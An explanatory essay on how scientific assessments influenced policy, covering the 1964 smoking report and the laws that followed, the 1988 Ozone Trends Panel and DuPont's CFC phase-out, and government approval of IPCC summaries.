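The report influenced this law, but mostly through the FTC. Several senators had introduced bills on packaging, labelling or tobacco in the early 1960s, and the Senate had passed none of them in 1963. Congress acted once the FTC was about to impose stronger requirements. If Ravech was right about the courts, the act weakened and delayed the warnings that smokers would otherwise have seen.

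One of the law's less noticed clauses did more for later policy by requiring the health secretary to report to Congress every year on the health consequences of smoking and add any recommendations for legislation. This gave a cabinet member part of the job that the second phase should have done, and it meant that regular reports followed the one from 1964. The small federal office that prepared them had many enemies. LeMaistre and his co-authors report that its annual budget stayed below $2.5 million and its staff fell from 43 to five after health officials moved it to Atlanta in 1974.

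### A complaint about television

In December 1966 a young lawyer, John Banzhaf, asked a New York television station for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. The station refused, and he complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. Under the FCC's fairness doctrine, a station that aired one side of a controversial public issue had to give the other side a hearing. In June 1967 the FCC ruled that cigarette commercials presented one side of such an issue by portraying smoking as desirable, and that stations carrying them must give significant time to the case against smoking.

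The FCC cited the 1964 report and the 1965 act as grounds for treating cigarettes differently from other products. The tobacco companies replied that the act had settled how much the public needed to be told. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *John F. Banzhaf, III v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968). The judges reasoned that Congress had forbidden compulsory statements inside cigarette advertisements but had not stopped regulators from requiring separate broadcasts. Their decision relied on substantial medical authority that smoking was dangerous, which the committee had helped to provide. The fairness doctrine was much older than the report, and Banzhaf came up with the idea of applying it to cigarettes. In 1964 the FCC had told Congress that it had no plans to act on smoking.

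The three networks broadcast 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968. As the 1965 act's limits on advertising rules neared their end, the FCC, in *In the Matter of Amendment of Part*, proposed banning cigarette commercials from radio and television, and wanted Congress to know this before it reviewed the law. Congress enacted its own ban, which took effect in 1971. The federal district court in Washington rejected the broadcasters' free-speech challenge in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971). By then the 1964 report was one of several federal reviews, and the act's approaching deadline explains the ban's timing better than any scientific finding does.

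The ban also ended stations' obligation to air anti-smoking messages in response to cigarette commercials, and cigarette consumption rose after the messages stopped. The companies moved their advertising money into print, and their spending on magazine advertising grew from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976.

### Indoor smoking and taxes

The 1964 committee assessed the danger to smokers, so its findings gave no direct support to laws protecting other people. The push for those laws began with non-smokers who found smoke unpleasant and borrowed the language of the civil rights movement. Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld called for a ban on smoking in confined public places in 1971, and his 1972 report was the first Surgeon General's report on smoking to treat other people's smoke as a hazard. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Minnesota required no-smoking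 areas in buildings open to the public in 1975.

The first major studies linking other people's smoke to lung cancer came out only in 1981. In 1986, the Surgeon General's report concluded that such smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. By then almost every state had some restrictions on smoking, so the finding cannot have caused the early laws, but it may well have helped them spread and become stricter. CDC reports that the number of communities with such laws nearly quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300, and Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988. The 1964 committee contributed indirectly, since the 1986 report followed its method and belonged to a series that existed because of the 1965 act.

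The committee had even less influence on cigarette taxes. The federal tax stayed at eight cents a pack from 1951 until 1983, so inflation reduced its real value for almost two decades after the report. Congress doubled the tax in 1983 mainly to raise revenue, and a much larger increase in 2009 helped pay for children's health insurance. Whatever the motive, taxes reduce smoking. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 4%.

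### How much less Americans smoked

Annual cigarette sales per adult, the usual measure of smoking, reached 4,345 in 1963, the highest figure ever recorded. The health economist Kenneth Warner writes in his foreword to the book by LeMaistre and colleagues that consumption dropped by 15% in the three months after the report but by only 5% over the whole of 1964.

| Year | Cigarettes per adult | Position in the sequence |
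|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 3,522 | First large studies of smokers with lung cancer |
| 1963 | 4,345 | Last year before the report |
| 1966 | 4,197 | First year of warnings on packs |
| 1970 | 3,969 | Last full year of compulsory anti-smoking broadcasts |
| 2022 | 759 | After decades of taxes and indoor bans |

Warner's figures compare one country before and after an event, with no comparison group. The sharp drop in early 1964 is still good evidence that the report and its publicity had an effect, because no new tax or law that could explain it took effect in those weeks. That argument weakens over longer periods. Consumption had also fallen in 1953 and 1954, after the first widely reported studies, then climbed to new highs. By 1966, consumption was only 3.4% below its peak.

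A comparison with the peak may understate the effect, though, because consumption per adult had grown by about 1.6% a year from 1950 to 1963. At that rate, it would have reached about 4,560 in 1966, and the actual figure was 8% lower. But growth might have slowed anyway, since nearly half of adults already smoked.

Economists have tried to separate these influences with time-series models. They estimate how consumption normally varies with price, income and advertising, then check whether it fell further than these factors predict in years with a health report or a new policy. James Hamilton, in *The Demand for Cigarettes* (1972), found that the compulsory anti-smoking broadcasts had reduced smoking by more than cigarette advertising had increased it. Warner, in *The Effects of the Anti-Smoking Campaign on Cigarette Consumption* (1977), found that single events such as the 1964 report had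 small, passing effects, but that years of publicity and policy together had a large one. He estimated that without them, Americans in the mid-1970s would have been smoking between a fifth and a third more. Because these models use only a few dozen yearly figures and the events came close together, they measure the effect of the whole campaign better than the effect of any one part.

British experience was similar. The economists A. B. Atkinson and J. L. Skegg found in *Anti-Smoking Publicity and the Demand for Tobacco in the U.K.* (1973) that the publicity around the 1962 report reduced smoking only temporarily. Britain is a poor comparison group for the American report of 1964, because British newspapers covered it too.

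The first shock may have faded because many Americans still doubted that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. In a 1966 Harris poll, 40% called it a major cause, about the same as the 38% who had called it a cause in Gallup's 1962 survey. Another 27% called it a minor cause, an answer Gallup had not offered, so belief in the link may have grown more than this comparison suggests. In a 1966 government survey, more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link was "not yet proved" because it was only statistical, as the industry had argued for a decade.

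### Who responded

Better evidence comes from comparing different groups over the same months. The economist Anna Aizer and the psychologist Laura Stroud, in *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health* (2010), used records of women who were pregnant between 1959 and 1966. The records included the women's own accounts of their smoking and their blood levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. After the report, better-educated women promptly cut back on smoking while less-educated women did not, and the health of the better-educated women's babies improved relative to that of the others. A general trend or a change in price is very unlikely to have caused such a sudden split, and the blood tests rule out that educated women had merely become more reluctant to admit smoking. The study covers only pregnant women, who had a particular reason to pay attention.

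Doctors had responded even earlier. Their smoking rate fell from about 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964, so it had halved before the committee reported. In a 1965 survey in Oregon, 36% of doctors said they had changed their tobacco use because of the report, though people don't always identify their own reasons accurately.

### Counting the lives saved

Warner writes in his foreword that 20 to 25 million Americans have died from smoking since 1964, and that at least 10 million more would have died without tobacco control. Estimates of this kind require an invented history in which nobody campaigned against smoking. A group of researchers that included Warner and the biostatistician Theodore Holford built one in *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-Related Premature Deaths in the United States, 1964–2012* (2014). They reconstructed when people born in each year had started and stopped smoking,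 and then estimated what those histories would have been if tobacco control had never emerged. In simplified form, the calculation for each age group and year is

deaths avoided = population × (smoking rate without tobacco control − actual smoking rate) × (smokers' death rate − non-smokers' death rate).

The full model also uses a separate death rate for former smokers. The researchers estimated that 8 million premature deaths were avoided by 2012, with a range of 7.4 to 8.3 million under other assumptions about how people would have smoked. On average, each person saved gained nearly 20 years of life.

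The death rates come from large studies and are fairly reliable, but no one can observe the smoking rates in the imagined history. That history also leaves out every tax, advertising restriction and indoor ban along with the 1964 report, so the 8 million cannot be credited to the committee alone. Even without the committee, some people would have learned of the danger from the published studies, as the doctors who quit in the 1950s did.

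## Settling disputed measurements: the 1988 Ozone Trends Panel

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About nine-tenths of it lies more than 10 km above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds that manufacturers used in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans and insulating foam and as solvents for electronics. They aren't flammable or poisonous, and they react with almost nothing. Because they are so unreactive, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, and they drift slowly up into the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone.

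In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Strong ultraviolet light splits a CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom, which goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule, then comes free again by using up a loose oxygen atom that could have formed new ozone. It can repeat this cycle thousands of times. Some CFCs last more than a century in the air, so ozone would go on disappearing long after factories stopped making them.

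### Forecasts without a measured loss

The US National Academy of Sciences assessed the theory several times. In 1976 it forecast that the world would eventually lose about 7% of its ozone if emissions continued. It raised the forecast to 16% in 1979 and had lowered it to 2 to 4% by 1983. The forecasts came from computer models of the stratosphere, and they changed whenever chemists remeasured the speed of an important reaction. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, counted at least 192 chemical reactions in the stratosphere and 48 more processes driven by light. Most models included about 150 or fewer of them.

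American policy roughly followed the forecasts. The government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, after the 16% forecast. The proposal stalled once the forecast fell, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the chemical company DuPont, points out that the Reagan administration had little sympathy for it anyway.

The companies could point to changing forecasts, but their better argument was that nobody had measured any ozone loss. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, made this point in 1979, and it still held six years later. About 150 scientists worked on the international assessment *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), scientists in 1985 expected substantial losses in later decades if emissions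 kept growing, but could not yet distinguish any loss caused by CFCs from natural variation.

Two other reports that year were more alarming. British scientists at Halley Bay in Antarctica found that ozone overhead in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, and an analysis of satellite data suggested that ozone was falling by about 1% a year worldwide. No model had predicted either loss. In *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, Parson (2003) follows both claims through the three years it took to check them. Scientists disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic loss, which some attributed to a change in the winds rather than to chlorine. The worldwide loss might not have been real, since the evidence came from two instruments on one ageing satellite.

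### Checking the instruments

In October 1986, NASA and four other American and international bodies set up the Ozone Trends Panel, which involved more than 100 scientists, to find out whether the measurements were right. Terry's committee on smoking had excluded anyone who had taken a public position, but this panel included Rowland, who had helped to propose the theory and had campaigned on it, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist who worked for DuPont. The panel could hardly have done without such people, because few others knew the instruments and the chemistry well enough. Because the panel had members from both sides of the dispute, neither side could easily accuse the other of choosing the numbers.

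Earlier assessments had mainly reviewed published papers. The members of the Ozone Trends Panel instead reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data themselves, according to the panel's *Introduction*. They applied the same error analysis to every record of how ozone varies with height, and ran models to compare with the results.

The satellite, Nimbus-7, had carried its two ozone instruments since October 1978. Each measured how much of the sun's ultraviolet light the atmosphere scattered back to space:

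share returned = light scattered back ÷ light arriving from the sun

Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so when a larger share of the sun's ultraviolet light returns to the satellite, there is less ozone. To measure the incoming sunlight, both instruments used the same diffuser plate, which reflected it into them. Years of exposure darkened the plate, making the sun look dimmer than it was. The share returned therefore seemed to grow, and ozone seemed to thin. The analysts who reported the worldwide loss had corrected for this darkening, but by too little. The panel concluded that nobody could work out the plate's rate of decay from the satellite's data, so those data could not yield a reliable trend by themselves.

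The panel checked the satellite's measurements against instruments on the ground. A Dobson spectrophotometer measures the total ozone overhead by comparing the strength of two ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs much more than the other. Technicians can recalibrate it, which they could not do with the Nimbus-7 satellite. The panel matched satellite readings with Dobson readings from nearly the same place and time in the Northern Hemisphere, and corrected the satellite record to fit. This reduced the estimated worldwide loss between October 1978 and October 1985 from about 7% to between 2 and 3%.

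Some of the remaining loss was natural. The sun's ultraviolet output, which creates ozone, rises and falls over about 11 years, and those seven years began near a peak and ended near a low. In models, this decline alone reduced ozone by 0.7 to 2%, from a quarter of the corrected loss to all of it.

Temperatures gave an independent check on the satellite's other result, that ozone near 50 km was falling by 3% a year. Ozone warms the air at that height by absorbing sunlight, and the air had cooled by about 1.7°C since 1979. That cooling was consistent with an ozone loss of less than 10%, whereas a decline of 3% a year would have meant a loss of about 20%.

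To find out whether ozone had really declined, the panel needed a record longer than one solar cycle, and only the Dobson stations had one. It used their data from 1969 to 1986 and allowed for two natural cycles. One was the solar cycle. The other was the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator that takes a little over two years to complete and moves ozone around the globe. In simplified form, such an analysis fits the equation

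ozone = seasonal average + (trend × time) + (a × solar activity) + (b × equatorial wind) + remainder

to the monthly readings. The numbers a and b measure how strongly ozone responds to each cycle, and the trend is the change that neither cycle accounts for.

| Where and when | Model prediction or earlier claim | Panel's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30–64° north, whole year, 1969–86 | Small loss (models) | 1.7–3.0% loss |
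| 30–64° north, winter, 1969–86 | 0.8–2.0% loss (models, for 30–60°) | 2.3–6.2% loss |
| Most of the globe, 1978–85 | About 7% loss (uncorrected satellite data) | 2–3% loss, partly solar |
| Near 40 km altitude, since 1979 | 5–12% loss (models) | 3% loss by satellite, 9% from the ground |
| Antarctica in spring, over a decade | No sudden loss (models) | More than 50% loss |

The biggest surprise was the size of the northern winter losses. Even the smallest observed loss was bigger than the largest the models predicted, and both ends of the observed range were about three times as high as those of the predicted range. The annual average partly hid this because summer losses were smaller.

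The panel was more certain that ozone had declined than it was about the cause. It wrote that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to rising levels of gases, mainly CFCs. There were too few Dobson stations in the tropics and most of the Southern Hemisphere to show a trend there. For Antarctica, the panel found strong evidence, largely from research flights in September 1987, that man-made chlorine was mainly to blame. C&EN (1988), a chemists' news magazine, reported that on one flight chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level as the plane entered the hole, while ozone plunged. A change in the winds alone would not have produced the chlorine monoxide, which is the ClO in the reactions above. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, later told the Senate that the report had implicated CFCs beyond dispute (*The Case of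 the Montreal Protocol*, 2005), but the panel did not go that far for the losses outside Antarctica.

The panel had also rejected the most alarming figure in the debate, a worldwide ozone loss based on satellite data, and found a loss less than half as large. Critics would therefore have found it hard to accuse the panel of exaggerating the smaller losses it confirmed.

### What the panel added to the treaty

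The treaty on CFCs was already six months old when the panel reported.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, which will halve CFC production |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont's chairman refuses a request from senators to stop making CFCs |
| 14 March 1988 | The US Senate unanimously approves ratification |
| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel releases its findings |
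| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs |
| June 1990 | In London, governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

So the panel did not cause the Montreal Protocol, or even the Senate's vote on it. The diplomats worked from models and the 1985 assessment. Benedick recalls that during the talks most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly. Maxwell and Briscoe think the hole still drove the talks, because a "hole" frightened the public in a way a declining trend could not. Both may be right, since the discovery could have changed the politics before anyone had explained it.

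The Protocol required countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels and cut it by half by 1998, according to a later summary from the Clinton White House. Developing countries that used little had ten more years. But halving production would not stop chlorine from building up. The amount of a long-lived gas in the air changes each year by

change = emissions − removal

and stays constant only if emissions fall to the rate of natural removal. In 1986 EPA officials had estimated that this would take an immediate cut of 85%. If they were right, the atmosphere could remove only 15% as much as the world was then emitting, and a cut of 50% would still leave emissions more than three times too high.

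The negotiators could have done this arithmetic without the panel, but the panel also found that ozone was already being lost at the existing level of chlorine. Letting chlorine rise for a while had seemed tolerable when the models predicted almost no loss for decades. In Antarctica, Benedick explains, the hole had appeared only after chlorine passed two parts per billion, and by 1988 the level was three. Holding it there would have made the hole permanent, and bringing it back down to two meant giving up CFCs almost entirely.

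The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September 1988 the head of EPA, Lee Thomas, called for a complete phase-out and cited the panel's finding that ozone losses exceeded predictions. But EPA had already pushed for a phase-out before the Montreal meeting, so the report may have strengthened Thomas's case for something he already wanted. The flights over Antarctica would also have brought some pressure without the panel. The timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* records that American lawmakers called for new negotiations in November 1987, four months before the panel reported. DuPont's case is more informative about the panel's influence, because the company rejected a phase-out shortly before the report and agreed to one shortly after it.

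### Why DuPont changed its mind

In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In February 1988, three senators asked it to stop. In a reply quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company, its chairman, Richard Heckert, stood by the promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", and that nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone. The panel reported 11 days later, and DuPont reversed its position nine days after that.

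DuPont said that it followed the science. McFarland and Joe Steed, the environmental manager of the company's CFC division, recommended cutting production as soon as the report was public, and senior managers agreed within days. One executive later told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects all week. Joseph Glas likewise wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had evolved with the best available information. Such statements are easy for a company to make and improve its reputation, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

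The dates support DuPont's account better. The results of the Antarctic flights had been public since the autumn, and Heckert evidently did not think they were enough. The most important new finding in March was the ozone loss over Europe and North America, where most of DuPont's customers lived.

McFarland's role complicates this account because he was the panel's only member from industry and presumably knew the main results before Heckert wrote to the senators. If he kept them confidential, the report was news to his managers, which is consistent with the company's story. If he told his managers, the findings alone cannot explain the reversal, because DuPont already knew about them when it refused. The difference after 15 March would then have been that regulators and customers knew as well. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont's officials expected the report to speed up regulation.

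Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit, and date DuPont's real decision to 1986. CFCs had become a poor business. The loss of the spray-can market had left American factories with too much capacity, and prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But nobody would pay that much while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont had dropped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. Only governments could create the market, by limiting CFCs everywhere. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit. The 1988 announcement did not surprise its rivals, and a manager at the British producer ICI said the end of CFCs had been clear for some time.

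DuPont could afford to give up CFCs because they had earned little since the late 1970s, but profit does not explain why it did so on 24 March. The company already knew what substitutes might sell for when Heckert signed his letter. He may have been trying to delay, since DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for the change and EPA wanted ten. Even so, something made the company shorten its timetable that month.

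DuPont's shift in 1986 had scientific as well as commercial reasons. That summer, Steed and McFarland had tested the effects of growing CFC production, using models and assumptions much like those of the 1985 international assessment. They found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario, and DuPont's management accepted their advice that production should not grow. An assessment had therefore probably already influenced the company before the Montreal talks began. The profits were smaller than DuPont had hoped, because electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them at all, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs. These later disappointments do not show what managers expected in 1986.

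Haas offers a third explanation, based on more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990. He argues that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries, brought information to governments and companies and persuaded them to act on it. By winning over the United States and DuPont, the network changed the situation that every other government and producer faced. McFarland fits this account well, because DuPont's own scientist had helped to produce the government panel's reading of the data, so the company's managers did not have to decide whether to trust it.

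This explanation is difficult to separate from DuPont's, since the network persuaded people mainly by showing them evidence. One test would be whether companies with a member in the network moved faster than companies without one. The European producers had nobody on the panel, and they did not move first. But they also had more to lose, because their governments still allowed CFCs in spray cans and they had gained market share from the American ban. The comparison is therefore consistent with Haas's theory but only weakly supports it.

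Parson's history makes profit look less likely as the main cause of the timing. Scientists resolved the two claims of 1985 in the year after the Protocol, and he traces how calls to eliminate CFCs then spread. The calls came from many groups, most of which had no substitutes to sell. DuPont had the same commercial motive and the same trusted scientist on 4 March as on 24 March. The report is the only important change known to have happened between those dates, apart from the Senate's vote, which only approved the existing treaty. It very probably explains when DuPont acted and why the company moved from a limit on production to ending it. Without the report, DuPont would probably still have left the business, but some years later.

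Some of the panel's influence on governments came through DuPont. Thomas said that the company's announcement showed substitutes could be available soon, which removed a main objection to a ban. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the industry's position, along with the stronger science, critical to the London agreement of 1990.

### Why carbon emissions are harder to cut

Diplomats soon took the ozone treaty as a model for dealing with climate change. Benedick had suggested in 1987, a year before the IPCC was founded, that climate needed a formal international assessment body like the one for ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that the economics were much less favourable for climate.

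Fewer than half a dozen large companies made most CFCs, and they could expect to sell the substitutes too. Customers would pay more, but CFCs were such a small part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner that even a substitute costing several times as much barely changed it. Customers worried mostly about having to scrap equipment early. Because regulation benefited a few powerful firms and spread the costs over millions of buyers, hardly anyone had a strong reason to fight it. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance of environmentalists and producers a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

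Cutting carbon emissions reverses this pattern. The costs fall heavily on particular industries, such as coal and oil, while the benefits are spread across the world and over many decades. A coal company has no special advantage in selling whatever replaces coal. Fuel is also a large part of the cost of electricity, steel and transport, so users notice when its price rises. Some companies, such as wind turbine makers, gain from climate policy, but in the 1990s they were small compared with the industries that stood to lose. An equally convincing assessment of climate change would have met far more resistance from industry.

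### A treaty that countries can tighten

The negotiators in Montreal expected the science to change, so Article 6 of the treaty requires member countries to review their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, they must convene expert panels to report to them. The 1965 cigarette act had required regular reports on smoking, but Congress still had to pass a new law each time it wanted to respond to one.

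The Protocol's members have a quicker option under Article 2, an "adjustment", which speeds up the cuts for any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Since 1990 that majority has had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, without parliaments having to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

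Article 6 is a weak legal trigger, in the terms used for American statutes. It obliges governments to commission an assessment and consider it, and Article 2 permits them to act on it, but they can also do nothing. The procedure made it easier for new science to affect policy by removing most of the delay between a finding and a binding rule.

Governments set up the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels in Helsinki in May 1989, and the first assessment was ready that July. UNEP (1989) reported measurable ozone losses over northern latitudes up to 1988. It also found that the processes destroying ozone over Antarctica had begun to appear in the Arctic, though without a comparable loss so far. In London the following June, governments adjusted the treaty to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. They also adopted an amendment that covered more chemicals and created a fund to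 help developing countries, which had argued that they had not caused the problem. Two years later, in Copenhagen, another adjustment brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The treaty now controls more than 90 chemicals, up from eight.

The panels have since divided the work. The scientific panel covers the atmosphere, and its authors settle their conclusions at a week-long meeting after outside experts review the drafts. Another covers the effects of ultraviolet radiation. The technology and economics panel, which includes experts from industry, tells governments which uses of a chemical they can replace and what it would cost. According to UNEP, this panel became a standing adviser that reports every year. Such advice was useful in London and afterwards because officials who accepted the science still had to know whether hospitals and cold stores could manage without CFCs.

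The full report of the newest scientific assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Its authors met for the last time in Geneva in July 2026, and the executive summary is already out. The 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that recovery could take up to a decade longer because of spacecraft debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories still use as raw materials, a use that the Protocol largely exempts.

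The ozone hole's size still varies greatly with the weather. In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of records because the winds that circle Antarctica were unusually strong. NOAA (2026) reported that the hole would have covered up to 3.5 million square kilometres more if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which DuPont and others developed to replace CFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut them too. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

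When the members met in Kigali again in November 2026, they considered another disputed measurement. The atmosphere contains more HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions can explain. The Ozone Secretariat writes that the meeting asked the scientific panel for further analysis and encouraged countries to voluntarily share estimates based on atmospheric measurements. The members also discussed new monitoring stations, mainly for the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

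## Having governments approve the text: how the IPCC agrees its summaries

Scientists who write for the IPCC must get governments to agree, line by line, to the short summary that most officials read, whereas those who assess the ozone layer decide their conclusions themselves.

### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

Before the IPCC, international advice on warming came from the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which began work in 1986. Three international bodies each chose two of its six members. Skodvin reports in *Origin and Design* that one observer compared the members to private consultants to the heads of those bodies. The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later the IPCC's first chair, told a colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments if their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part.

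The US Department of Energy had rejected the report of the 1985 Villach conference because government officials had not prepared it, while other agencies took the threat of climate change more seriously. As a compromise, the United States proposed an "intergovernmental mechanism", and the executive council of the World Meteorological Organization asked for one in May 1987. Benedick, who made his own proposal that summer, believed that a larger and more diverse group would be more credible. Some officials who usually opposed environmental measures supported him because they expected governments to gain more control over the science. Environmental groups feared that politics would distort the science.

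Benedick's recommendation came after the council's request, so the idea was not his alone, but other accounts support his description of the motives. Skodvin thinks the United States probably wanted more control over the process, and Allan (2014), a review of the literature on climate governance, describes the panel as a way to "reassert governmental control". The new panel's members were states, and an American chaired its first working group on policy responses, reportedly using the position to argue that nothing more was urgent.

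### From outline to approved sentence

The IPCC has three working groups, on the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways to cut emissions. Each writes a volume of more than 1,000 pages, with a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. Under the rules in IPCC (2013), experts first meet to draft an outline, which governments then approve. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" even in the outline.

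Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Each working group's elected bureau selects from the nominees and can add people nobody nominated. It has to aim for a range of views and regions, with at least one author from a developing country. The 2013 volume on physical science had 209 lead authors (Hicks and Ward, 2013, *IPCC report writing process*).

Outside experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. Review editors, who must not have written the chapter, help ensure it is balanced. The 2014 volume on cutting emissions drew more than 38,000 comments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), a day-by-day record of the meeting that approved the volume's summary. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the summary, and governments submit another round of written comments on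 it.

Finally, delegates and authors meet for about a week. A sentence appears on a screen, the authors explain it from the podium, and delegates ask for changes. If a few countries object, they huddle with the authors in a corner. If many object, a contact group meets in another room, led by one delegate from a rich country and one from a developing country. The chair takes silence as agreement. When the delegates can't agree, they can record the dissent in a footnote or delete the sentence.

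Few governments like being named in a footnote. Hughes describes in *The Politics of Approval* how Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected to the 1995 summary on climate science, but dropped one objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

Authors can in practice block changes that contradict their chapters. The written rule is only that the chapters' coordinating authors "should be consulted" about consistency, but De Pryck explains that the IPCC could not change a statement without the authors' consent unless it was prepared for severe criticism. Authors have no matching power to keep a sentence in. Chris Field, who co-chaired the working group on impacts, told the Associated Press, in *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), that scientists can move findings into or out of a summary, while governments can only move them out. Authors can still threaten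 to leave, as some did in 2014 over a paragraph on climate justice, and the delegates then became more cooperative.

Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, without debating them line by line. Acceptance means that they judge the chapters to be comprehensive, objective and balanced. After that, authors may change a chapter only to make minor edits or to bring it into line with the approved summary.

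Some governments participate much more than others. Hughes counted the recorded interventions during the approval of the three summaries of 2021 and 2022. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of them. Most countries that attend the meetings on the IPCC's final overview reports send one delegate, who can't be in two contact groups at once.

### Scales for confidence and likelihood

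The IPCC's authors describe uncertainty on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how strong the evidence is and how much the literature agrees. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, and there are matching terms for improbable outcomes. A claim can deserve very high confidence even when the outcome it describes is uncertain, as with the claim that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

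The finding on what has caused the warming has become stronger with each assessment.

| Assessment | Finding in short | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fits the models but could be natural | None given |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the past 50 years' warming | At least 66% |
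| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since mid-century | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to have been the main cause since mid-century | At least 95% |
| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the air, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, describes the latest version as leaving no room for doubt. It is also a slightly smaller claim than the one before, since it does not say how much of the warming people caused. (The 2021 report's best estimate was practically all of it.)

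Governments argued over these words in 2007, when China and Saudi Arabia proposed deleting "very" from "very likely", or changing the phrase to "increasingly very likely". The authors' wording survived, and 14 years later every government approved the word "unequivocally". The need for government approval has therefore not stopped the IPCC from strengthening its most important finding as the evidence improved.

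### What approval gains

Governments find the text harder to reject because they had a say in it. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest assessment and so had "full ownership of its contents". Diplomats generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved statement in the treaty talks, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court.

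A government can approve a summary and still distance itself from it. After approving the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. But it did not dispute any specific finding, and it would probably have found a report by independent scientists easier to dismiss.

### Berlin, April 2014

The most damaging approval session took place in Berlin in April 2014, over the summary on cutting emissions. The authors wanted to show emissions for each of the World Bank's four income groups of countries. They argued that income predicted a country's emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed.

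The Kyoto Protocol had set emission targets only for developed countries, and governments were negotiating its successor. Grouping countries by income would have drawn attention to the fast growth of emissions in middle-income countries. According to Carbon Brief, the political scientist David Victor and colleagues, who had worked on the report, wrote that these countries' participation in future agreements was essential. Opponents replied that grouping countries by income at one date biased the results and ignored history. They had a point, because a country's income today doesn't show how much it emitted in the past, and any grouping suggests something about who should cut emissions.

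A contact group met over three days. The authors offered to remove the word "income" from everything but a footnote, and several countries still refused. The delegates then deleted three figures, part of a fourth, and the accompanying paragraphs. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others also opposed keeping references to the chapters where readers could find the analysis, and the delegates deleted those references too.

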